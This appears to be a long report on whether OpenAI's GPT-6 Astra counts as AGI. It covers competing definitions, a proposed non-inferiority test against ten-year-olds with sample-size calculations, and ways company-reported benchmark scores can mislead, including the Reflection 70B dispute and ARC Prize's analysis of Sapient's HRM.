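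Strict methods also have a weakness, because their results depend on how finely the assessor divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% at reasoning about new problems. Fourati shows that this score falls to about 5% when it is calculated as the geometric mean of the scores for the five skills that make up the ability, because GPT-5 scored zero at one of them, working out a hidden rule from feedback. With enough subdivisions, an assessor could find a zero in almost any person or machine. The company and the assessor should therefore agree on the list of abilities and the method before the test, and publish every score along with the total.

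### What researchers have tested on Astra

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, assessed Astra against the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. ARC Prize had tested Astra independently on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI supplied most of the other direct results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions; and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks.

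The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, the best-known proposal. It also listed proposals that require much more than answering questions. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to make coffee in a home it has never seen. In the Robot Student Test, it takes university courses alongside people, and in the Nilsson Employment Test, it has to do jobs that people are paid for. The society's summary of the evidence on Astra covers reasoning, science, programming and professional work on a computer, but not physical tasks like making coffee in an unfamiliar home.

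According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society sorted the evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities it found no comparable test for. It concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI.

That is a weaker conclusion than a finding that Astra isn't AGI, because a system may well have abilities that nobody has tested. If a definition requires every ability on a list, one clear failure refutes the claim, but confirming it takes a result for every item. If the definition requires only most of the abilities, a few gaps may not matter. Results from older models are reasonable evidence where newer models rarely get worse, as in conversation, but are less reliable where the developer has changed how the model behaves.

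Gary Marcus was more negative. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria in his bet with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The panel that will decide the bet has not ruled on Astra.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best-known academic case for this view in the journal *Nature* in early 2026. They argue that people apply a harsher standard to machines than to each other. No human is perfect, an expert in every field or free of odd mistakes, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability. Current language models qualify by an ordinary standard because they can converse, write, program, solve mathematics problems and answer questions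 on almost any subject. They add that a machine, like an intelligent alien, wouldn't have to think the way people do.

Forrester adds that independent critics keep moving the standard towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the tasks from his bet, several of which require Nobel- or Pulitzer-quality work. The complaint is fair about the bet, since almost no human would pass. But *A Definition of AGI* doesn't support Forrester's verdict either, because its standard is the abilities of an educated adult and the most recent score is GPT-5's 57%.

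The most serious reply to the four researchers is that current systems can't store new memories as every healthy adult can. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, and Diario TI notes that Forrester's own analysts found that Astra's learning was limited to a single session and its collaboration was still unreliable. An employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would need the same training every morning.

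A defender could answer that some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories, and their families and doctors still regard them as intelligent. This is a good answer to the question of whether the word "intelligent" applies. It helps an employer less, because a person with that injury usually cannot hold an ordinary job without support, and an AI system with the same limitation would need support too.

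Critics also object to inferring general ability from particular tests. One expert interviewed by ACS thought that the publicity around Astra moved "far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to announcing a new era. An AI system's score, unlike a person's, is a poor guide to its other abilities, so the argument for AGI is strongest for abilities that researchers have tested directly. It is probably right for conversation, writing and mathematics, and a reader who means only those abilities by "general intelligence" can reasonably accept it. But it does not establish that a current system could replace an average adult, which is what many people understand when a company says "human-level".

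### Asking who wrote the definition

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, developed DAF-AGI, a framework for people who must decide whether to adopt someone else's definition, such as officials in a country that imports its AI. It doesn't offer a new definition. One part rates a definition on five criteria for how well it can settle a public claim. This includes identifying details that the wording leaves unstated, such as which humans "better than the average human" refers to, at which tasks, and with what help.

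In the other part, the user audits the people behind the definition by recording who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the certification, and who may change the definition later. A company's interest in the verdict doesn't make its definition wrong. But Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm that has to comply with it, which people would distrust however good its technical content was.

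To demonstrate the framework, Aguilera Briones applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on the kind of definition:

- A definition based on task performance certified the claim.
- Google DeepMind's levels, the psychometric profile and Chollet's measure of learning did not.
- The economic definition gave no verdict, because that would require evidence of AI replacing workers.
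- The deflationary position rejected the question.

The claim sounds convincing because it combines phrases from two kinds of definition. It takes "well-educated adult" from the psychometric definition, which is strict because it covers ten abilities, including memory, and "many cognitive tasks" from a much more lenient kind. Anyone who hears the two together may assume that the system has passed the strict test.

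Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and carried out the demonstration alone, so the scores are one person's informed opinion. Different raters might give different scores, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people still need to apply the framework independently. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The audit questions are useful without the scores, because an assessor can answer most of them from public records.

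Such an audit would show that Huang had a commercial interest in his September 2026 announcement. The Next Web (2026) reported that he praised Astra for having been trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and mentioned another 400,000 processors to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men's companies profit when customers believe that large data centres produce AGI. Critics can have a stake too. Marcus has bet Brundage that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. The money goes to charity, but his reputation as a forecaster depends partly on the outcome.

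### Which definition suits which decision

Investors should use an economic definition, because they are buying a share of future earnings. The Charter's wording is too broad for this, but an investor can narrow it by specifying the work, the price and a limit on supervision. A company might promise that by the end of 2027 its system will settle 30% of the claims at three paying insurers for less than their staff cost, with a person checking no more than one claim in twenty. Calling the system human-level AI would add little to such a promise. Three days after Huang's post, Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why investors did not care, in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

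A customer needs results for the tasks the system will do in its business. A travel agency that wants a system to handle bookings from start to finish should ask for the success rate at every step, because one unreliable step can spoil most bookings. It should also check a profile of the system's abilities for weaknesses that could affect the work. An average across all human abilities would mostly cover abilities the agency will never use.

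For a regulator concerned with dangerous uses, both the mean and the minimum score are misleading, because a single strong ability can do harm. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, and that OpenAI says the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's web browser. Poor results on other tasks, such as jigsaws, would not make the model less dangerous. The regulator should set a threshold for each hazardous ability and apply it whether or not anybody calls the system AGI, so that a company can't avoid the rules by using a more modest term.

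Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reassess their plans in response to observable triggers: when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or when AI carries out more than half of AI research. For employment policy, they would wait for evidence from the labour market, such as workers losing their jobs to AI. An economic definition is suitable for that purpose, although it would be met far too late to guide computer security.

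Researchers can choose a definition according to what they want to explain. Chollet's measure suits studies of how systems learn, as long as the researchers also report the training that came before the test. A psychometric profile is better for identifying missing abilities and tracking progress between models. In either case, the separate scores are more useful than the total because researchers who disagree with the weights can recombine them.

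None of these definitions compares AI with a ten-year-old. The psychometric one is probably the easiest to adapt, because most major IQ tests draw on the same theory and many have norms for children. An assessor could keep the ten abilities, remove adult material such as calculus, and replace the well-educated adult with the median ten-year-old. The system would then have to reach the children's median in each ability separately, so excellent arithmetic could not make up for being unable to remember yesterday's lesson. Physical tasks such as packing a school bag would need a separate test, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills.

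## Designing a fair test of the ten-year-old claim

Testing the ten-year-old claim requires a procedure as well as a definition. The test described here adapts a procedure that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten abilities. It proposes that testers give an AI system and a group of people the same set of many tasks for each ability, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on that ability. The procedure is meant for comparisons with adults who have finished secondary school, so the test here replaces them with ten-year-olds. It also adds a rule for passing.

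### Ten abilities and what to leave out

The first two columns below follow Burnell and colleagues. The example tasks are new suggestions for ten-year-olds.

| Ability | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Making sense of images, sounds and text | Say what changed between two short videos of a room |
| Generation | Producing speech, text or actions | Describe a drawing so that somebody else can copy it |
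| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Count the red cars in a street video, but report any dog |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Learn an invented card game |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Retell a story an hour later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Work out from clues who broke a vase |
| Metacognition | Knowing what one knows | Say how likely each of one's answers is to be right |
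| Executive functions | Planning and controlling one's actions | Sort cards by a rule that changes halfway |
| Problem solving | Combining abilities to overcome an obstacle | Plan a day out with a bus timetable and a budget |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to people | Watch children playing, and say who feels left out and what would help |

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Four tasks per ability is a reasonable minimum. The assessor will have to write many of these tasks from scratch. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced a contest for new tests, listed learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in existing evaluations.

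The original list includes motor control, the ability to move a body or robotic limbs, under generation. This test leaves it out because a software company without a robot would otherwise fail, whatever its system could do. The omission is serious because packing a school bag and playing outside are a large part of what people picture a ten-year-old doing. Every published result must therefore state that the test excluded physical tasks. If a company claims its system can do anything a ten-year-old can, it should also take a separate test in which its robot and the children pack real bags. The assessor should report that score separately.

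### New tasks that can tell children apart

The tasks have to be new, and the company must not see them before it hands over the version to be tested. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. Task writers can still use published school tests to judge how hard a new question should be, if the tests come with the share of pupils who answered each question correctly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses released questions from the TIMSS school tests that come with these figures. Task writers cannot reuse the published questions themselves, because models may have trained on them.

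If a test is so easy that nearly every child gets full marks, a system that is much weaker than the children on harder material will get full marks too. Drug trials can have a similar problem. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Where ethics allow, its preferred design adds a third group of patients who receive a placebo, so that if the established drug does not beat the placebo, researchers know something is wrong with the trial.

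To check that the tasks can distinguish ten-year-olds from younger children, the assessor can also give all of them to 40 eight-year-olds. A year of development at this age is worth roughly 10 points on an IQ-type scale, so the eight-year-olds should score about 20 points below the ten-year-olds. If the eight-year-olds do about as well on any one ability, the tasks for that ability cannot measure a ten-year-old level, and the assessor must replace them before anyone scores the system.

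### Finding the children and keeping their attention

Human baselines in AI research are often poor. Romero and colleagues list samples that are small or chosen for convenience, people and models taking different versions of a test, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems at building applications, compared them with two people and noted that such comparisons are rare for AI agents. The two people could use an AI coding assistant, which is sensible for comparing ways of working but would be useless for finding out what a child can do.

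The assessor should give ten-year-olds the same test as the system, in the same weeks, rather than rely on published age norms. Borrowing a baseline from an earlier study is cheaper, but the tasks are seldom identical. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents experiments from psychology, took most of its human figures from the original studies. Its pictures for one visual task are probably easier than the photographs in the source study, so people would probably score higher on them than the baseline suggests, and the AI agents look better than they should. *CogArena* plans to fix this by testing people on its own platform.

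The company and the assessor agree on a country and a language. The assessor then picks ordinary schools at random from across the country, and a few ten-year-olds at random from each school. Some parents will refuse, and the children who remain may be above average, so the report should give the refusal rate.

A trained tester sits with each child at school. If children took the test at home, some would ask a chatbot or a parent, and the company's system would be compared partly with other AI systems. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites estimates that between 5% and 35% of people who answer online surveys use language models to write their answers.

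Bored children lower the baseline, which makes the test easier for the system. Nine of the abilities have four tasks each, at four minutes per task, for a total of about 144 minutes. The learning task takes another hour, so the tester spreads the work over five sessions of about 40 minutes. Each child receives the same small gift whatever the score. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark on when to follow or break a rule, caught inattentive adults with dummy questions that told them which answer to choose. A few such questions would show whether the children are still listening.

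A fair test includes the children who score badly. In the human experiment for *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the researchers excluded 17 of 58 sessions because participants answered less than 80% of trials correctly. That may be reasonable for studying how people who have mastered a task do it. But if an assessor dropped the lowest-scoring 29% of ten-year-olds, the average of the rest would be about 7 points higher, and a system that matched ordinary children could fail. The assessor should exclude a child only for reasons that are fixed in advance and unrelated to the score, such as illness or a fire alarm.

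### The same instructions, tools and time

*GAIN* gave people and language models the same instructions, except that people answered with buttons instead of structured text. The ten-year-old test follows that example. The tester reads each instruction aloud to the child, and the system receives the same words as sound or text. Nobody may replace the pictures, videos and sounds in the tasks with descriptions, because the test partly measures the ability to turn a scene into words. The child and the system get the same practice items and feedback.

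Tools are harder to equalise. Burnell and colleagues think it best to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because users will never use the model without them. But they also point out that internet access would turn a test of memory for history into a test of searching. At a minimum, they want people to get the same tools as the system. But a ten-year-old can't do much with a programming environment, so equal access wouldn't make the test fair.

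The main test therefore allows the child paper and pencil and the system an equivalent space for notes. It excludes the internet, calculators, programs the system writes during the test, calls to outside models and help from staff. The company may ask for a second run with everything its customers get, and the assessor reports that result separately.

The time limits are also equal, and the clock keeps running while the system computes. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as one of the ten abilities, partly because it depends on hardware, but they recommend measuring it everywhere. The company may choose the hardware but must disclose it. If the system finishes a task correctly after the limit, the assessor notes this without changing the score.

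### Teaching something new and returning five days later

The learning task gives the child and the AI system the same lessons, using games and words invented for the test. In one of its four parts, the tester explains a card game with 24 unfamiliar cards, shows three rounds and lets the child play ten practice rounds with feedback. The child then plays ten scored rounds against a simple computer opponent. The other parts teach twelve invented words, a way of sorting strange objects, and a procedure that the learner only watches someone else carry out.

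Five days later, the tester returns and has the child play the card game again, use the words, sort new objects and repeat the procedure, all without a reminder. The tester then changes one rule of the game so that the lowest card wins instead of the highest. A learner that understood the game should adapt within a round or two, while one that only stored its earlier moves may keep making them.

The tester has to use the same running copy of the system on both visits. Between visits, the system handles fifty unrelated tasks, just as the child goes to school, so the company cannot leave the lesson open in the model's working context. The system may keep any notes it makes by itself. The child may keep notes too, in a notebook that the tester takes away and brings back.

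The score for learning comes from the second visit. If a system acquires knowledge and then loses it, Burnell and colleagues would classify the loss as a failure of memory. The test counts it under learning because few parents would say a child had learned a game on Monday if she couldn't play it on Saturday. The assessor publishes the scores from both visits so that anyone who prefers the other classification can use it.

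### A rule for passing

For each ability, the assessor converts the results to a scale on which the ten-year-olds average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The simplest rule, requiring at least 100 on every ability, would usually fail a system exactly as good as the children. Such a system would score below 100 on each ability about half the time by chance, so with ten independent abilities it would pass them all only about once in 1,024 attempts.

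Looking for a statistically significant difference is worse, because a company can pass more easily by running a smaller study. If it tested only five children, its model could score 10 points below them and the company could still report no significant difference. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, finding no significant difference may mean that two things are equal or that the researchers collected too little data.

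A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is that the system is worse than the children by at least a set margin, Δ, and the company has to provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) used this kind of test to compare AI agents with leading human experts at working out what unfamiliar software does, with a margin of one point on its scale of understanding.

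The margin here is 5 points, or about half a year of development. Children called "ten" range from ten to almost eleven and average about ten and a half, so a system half a year behind that average would match a child who has just turned ten. A larger margin would allow systems at the level of nine-year-olds to pass.

Both sides must agree on the margin before the test, or the company could choose one to fit its result. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards and also rejects margins chosen only because a study of affordable size can meet them. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) describes a method that derives the margin from how much human experts differ when they look for seizures in recordings from newborn babies. That method doesn't suit the ten-year-old claim, because ten-year-olds differ so much that the margin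 would be worth well over a year of development.

### How many children

The number of children needed for one ability is:

n = (z<sub>1−α</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the children's standard deviation and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is a full margin worse, set at 5%. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of passing a system that truly equals the children's average, set at 80%. The two z values are the points on a standard bell curve below which 95% and 80% of cases fall, 1.645 and 0.842:

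n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 55.6

The assessor therefore needs 56 children for one ability. If the system must pass all ten, however, the chances multiply. With 80% power for each of ten independent abilities, a system equal to the children would pass them all only 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). To reach 80% overall, each ability needs a power of 0.8<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 97.8%, which has a z value of 2.013:

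n = (1.645 + 2.013)² × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 120.4

That makes 121 children, who all take the tests for all ten abilities. The margin has a much larger effect on the number than the requirement to pass everything:

| Margin in points | Share of the standard deviation | Children for one ability | Children for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 56 | 121 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 155 | 335 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 619 | 1,338 |

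*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compared exam questions written by AI with real ones, used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. It described 0.3 as lenient and 0.1 as impractical because of the sample required. By that standard the 5-point margin is lenient, and an assessor with enough money should choose 3 points. The European Medicines Agency is also stricter about false passes, normally accepting only a 2.5% chance of one. Applying that limit would raise the numbers for a 5-point margin from 56 and 121 to 71 and 143.

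The figure of 121 is based on treating the ten abilities as independent. But children who are good at one tend to be good at others, so a sample of unusually bright children will raise the baseline for several abilities together. A system equal to the children is therefore more likely either to pass all ten or to fail several, and somewhat fewer than 121 would be enough.

The formula also treats the system's score as known exactly. For the usual case of two groups, NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool from an Indian veterinary research institute, multiplies the formula by 1 + 1/k, where k is the ratio of the group sizes. In a worked example from UC Davis Health, with a standard deviation of 25 and a margin of 12, two equal groups need 54 people each. If one group's average were known exactly, the other group would need only 27.

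An AI system falls between these cases, because the assessor can run it many times but its answers vary. Suppose its score on an ability has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With 25 runs, the assessor would need about 260 children, and with 400 runs, about 125. Extra runs usually cost less than testing extra children.

Two practical allowances raise the number again. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each adds less information than a child drawn from the whole country. With four children per school and a typical correlation of 0.1 between schoolmates, the sample has to be 1.3 times as large. If one child in ten also misses the second visit, the total is:

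125 × 1.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 181

Four children from each of 46 schools would be enough, with three to spare.

With a sample of this size, the system passes on an ability if it scores above about 97.2, because a system with a true score of 95 or less would be unlikely to score that high by chance. A score below about 92.8 is good evidence that the system is more than 5 points worse than the children. The assessor should report any score in between as unresolved rather than as a failure.

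Requiring the system to pass on all ten abilities protects the public better than it protects the company. If the system is truly 5 or more points worse than the children on even one ability, it has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But a system truly 2 points worse on every ability, which is well within the margin, would pass all ten only about 3% of the time. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes the same trade-off for drugs that must succeed on several measures. False successes become rarer, but trials are more likely to miss a real benefit. A company that expects its system to be slightly below the average child can pay for a larger sample. With the equivalent of 300 independently chosen children, a system 2 points worse on every ability would have about a 70% chance of passing.

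### Three results and what the company may publish

The scores below are invented. All three systems have an average above 100, but only System A passes.

| Ability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 99 | 82 | 101 |
| Generation | 112 | 121 | 114 |
| Attention | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Learning, second visit | 98 | 88 | 84 |
| Memory | 115 | 118 | 109 |
| Reasoning | 118 | 112 | 120 |
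| Metacognition | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Executive functions | 102 | 99 | 103 |
| Problem solving | 110 | 108 | 112 |
| Social cognition | 101 | 98 | 102 |
| **Average** | **106** | **102** | **105** |

System A passes on every ability, so its company may publish this sentence: "On each of ten mental abilities, our system [version] performed at the level of the average ten-year-old in [country], to within about half a year of development; the test did not include physical tasks." The company may not add that the system is better than children at reasoning unless it announced beforehand that it would test for this.

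System B passes only on its average score. Its company may write: "Our system's average score across ten mental abilities was close to that of ten-year-olds, but it was clearly behind them at perception, learning and metacognition; the test did not include physical tasks." The company may not shorten this to "the level of a ten-year-old". The FDA similarly warns that combined measures can look favourable even when a drug has harmed patients in an important respect.

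System C fails only on learning. Suppose it scored 101 on the first visit and 84 on the second. Its company may write: "Our system matched ten-year-olds on nine of ten mental abilities. It learned new skills as well as they did, but five days later it had lost much of what it learned. The test did not include physical tasks." The product could still be useful, as long as customers know about the forgetting.

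Alongside its claim, the company should publish all the scores and a description of the children's test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, is a good model. Under this standard, researchers should report how many people were in the human baseline, how they were recruited, how much time they had, what they were paid, and how their test differed from the AI's.

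### Objections from the company

A company may object that the test favours human ways of working. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* partly avoids this problem because it defines abilities by what a system achieves, however it does so. But a system may still fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the distinction between performance, what a test-taker does on the day, and competence, what it is able to do. For example, a system that sees well would perform badly if the interface shrank every picture.

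The company should therefore connect its system to the practice items before the test and fix any such problems. After a failure, the assessor can also run a control experiment, such as repeating the test with larger pictures, which *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends for checking rival explanations. If the score rises sharply, the company may publish that finding next to the failed result. The bias can also help machines, as when a test asks for digits from memory. Using several formats reduces the bias in both directions but cannot remove it. However, the company chose to compare its system with a child, so it has little ground to object to children's tasks as such.

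Cost is a more practical problem. Testing 184 ten-year-olds and 40 eight-year-olds for about 3.4 hours each would take roughly 760 hours and cost about $46,000 if testers are paid $60 an hour. Writing and trying out the tasks, travelling to 46 schools and running the system could bring the total to about $250,000, though this is a guess. That is less than half a percent of the $55 million in funding that the startup Elorian announced, but a company of twelve people may not be able to afford it.

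Several companies could share the children's results if all their systems took the test in the same weeks, before any of the tasks became known. A small company could also begin with the ability its system is most likely to fail. Testing learning alone requires 56 children, before the practical allowances. A pass would support only a claim about learning, but a score clearly below the margin would refute the claim to match ten-year-olds on all ten abilities.

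Developers may also train their systems for the test. Secret tasks prevent memorisation, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest that withholds some of its games for this reason. But a developer can still train a system on hundreds of similar games. This is not necessarily cheating, because a system that can learn any new card game well has a real ability. To check whether the skill is that broad, the assessor can announce the format of three of the four tasks for each ability and keep the fourth secret. If a system does far better than the children on the announced formats and far worse than them on the secret ones, coaching is the likely reason.

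A company could cheat most easily during the five days between the two visits. If it runs the system on its own servers, it could read the first lesson and train the system on the game before the tester returns. The assessor should keep the running copy on computers that the company's staff cannot access. If the company refuses to hand over its model, an independent engineer can monitor the servers for those five days, and the published result should say that the company kept control of the machines.

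## Checking results that a company reports

An assessor who lacks the resources to test 184 children must work from what the company has published, which may be a video, a table of scores or only a press release. The evidence can take five forms: a demonstration, a benchmark score reported by the company, access for outsiders, a held-out test by a third party, and a replication. It makes sense to look for them in this order, because a video takes minutes to check and a replication takes months, and each form rules out some explanations that the weaker ones leave open.

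### From a video to a replication

A demonstration, if the recording is genuine, shows that the system produced the result at least once, but not how often it fails. A robot that makes coffee correctly in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), so a company that keeps trying can nearly always film a success. An assessor should ask for the number of attempts and an uncut recording. Many companies publish clips without a note about editing, but a footnote in OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* discloses that the clips of the model using a computer are edited excerpts.

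A benchmark covers a fixed set of tasks, so a single lucky success cannot produce a high score. But when a company reports its own score, readers have to trust that it calculated the score correctly and that the model had not already seen the questions. In September 2024, Matt Shumer of the startup HyperWrite announced a model called Reflection 70B with impressive scores. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis could not reproduce them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored no better than Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta. Shumer said something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the files. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reported that some users found signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was producing the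 answers.

Outsiders could raise these doubts within days because they had access to the model. Access makes it hard for a company to invent a score, and it lets outsiders try tasks the company did not choose. It does not rule out the possibility that the model memorised the answers, because outsiders often use the same public questions as the company.

A held-out test, whose items the developer has not seen and the model was not trained on, largely removes that problem. ARC Prize keeps a set of its puzzles offline for this purpose. It calls the set "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the developer's servers, where they might leak. A good result on such a test still does not show why the system passed or whether the test measures the ability the company claims.

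In a replication, another team tries to reproduce the result with its own equipment, which guards against a mistake by one tester. Ideally, the team also rebuilds the system or removes parts of it, which can reveal what produced the score. But replication can't show that the system has claimed abilities the test doesn't measure. For example, ten teams could confirm a perfect score on jigsaws without learning whether the system can comfort a friend, as a ten-year-old child can.

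### How a true number can mislead

A company can report an accurate score and still give a false impression. The table lists seven ways this happens and what a reader can look for.

| Problem | How it flatters the system | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contain test items or close copies | High scores on old or public items and much lower ones on new items |
| Favourable harness | The software supplies memory or tools that the other systems lack | A footnote about settings, or different harnesses in one comparison |
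| Selected tasks | The company leaves out tests that went badly | Empty cells, or tests that disappear between releases |
| Many attempts | The company reports the best of several tries, or a vote among them | Words such as "up to", "best" or "maximum" |
| Hidden human help | A person steers the system or picks its best answers | Cuts and long pauses, with no full log |
| Undisclosed cost | The system uses far more computing than a customer would pay for | A score without a price or time per task |
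| Criteria written by the claimant | The company defines success to suit its system | A new definition and a success in the same announcement |

One possible sign of contamination is that a model uses information it wasn't given. ARC's puzzles consist of coloured grids, which a language model receives as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) describes models that used the correct colour for each number although nobody had mentioned the colours, which suggests that they had seen ARC data in training.

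Testing a model on new items is a more direct check. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses software flaws that were already known. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected such results, so it built another version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop. Public test items can also mislead developers. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winner of an ARC-AGI-3 contest found the public games an unreliable guide to the score on the hidden ones.

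When a company reports a long table of results, it is hard to tell whether it selected tasks that favor its model. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of finding details in very long texts. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning about long documents, customer support, and scientific programming. Both long-text results can be true, because finding a passage is easier than reasoning about many of them. OpenAI also reported Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor 60.9, but not in the opening paragraphs, which mention three near-perfect scores.

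Repeated attempts can add a lot to a score. Tiny Recursive Models are small puzzle-solving systems that followed the one from Sapient discussed below. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that taking a vote among 1,000 answers from one of these systems raised its score by 10.75 percentage points over a single answer. Reporting the best of several settings also raises a score, but by less. OpenAI's scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort", which means the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. If six settings are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of the six scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

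That may explain a change in Astra's headline score. Journalists received a draft that gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two effort settings lower, so OpenAI probably replaced the maximum-effort score with the highest score. The difference hardly matters here, but the same choice could change the outcome of a close comparison.

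OpenAI also changed five figures after publishing the post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI thought the changes were less sinister, since scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed when they revise a figure. Until they do, an assessor should save a dated copy of the page.

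The chess-playing "Turk", first exhibited in 1770, relied on a human player hidden inside its cabinet. Today, hidden help may come from a member of staff who restarts a stuck robot, or from another company's model, as users suspected with Reflection 70B. A complete log that includes every message from staff would settle most such doubts.

ARC Prize (2025) shows how to report cost. It gives the winning score in its 2025 contest, 24%, together with the cost of $0.20 per task. It also helps to know what people are paid for such work. ARC Prize paid the people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

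### Sapient's small model

In June 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The company said HRM had solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks. HRM has 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Sapient attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details.

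Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model solved 32% in about nine hours, at a cost of $148.50. It solved 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

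Sapient's number was essentially sound, and the drop from 41% on the public puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones is no sign of cheating. ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and it would have expected a model that had merely fitted the public puzzles to score about 10% or less on the hidden ones. With 400 public and 100 hidden puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 9-point gap from chance alone would not be very surprising.

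Its explanation of the score held up less well. ARC Prize replaced HRM's brain-inspired modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design behind today's language models, and the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. The brain-inspired design may contribute even less than that, because nobody had tuned the transformer and HRM used more computing. A loop that feeds each answer back into the model for correction mattered much more. One round of correction added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

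ARC Prize also found that training on some puzzles did little to help HRM solve others. Sapient had trained it on 960 tasks, including the example pairs (but not the answers) of the 400 evaluation puzzles. When trained on those 400 alone, it still reached 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code and never sees the example pairs when it answers. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training, whereas a child can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle by looking at its examples. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that the later system also depends on these codes, with accuracy falling to zero when a blank or random code replaced the correct one.

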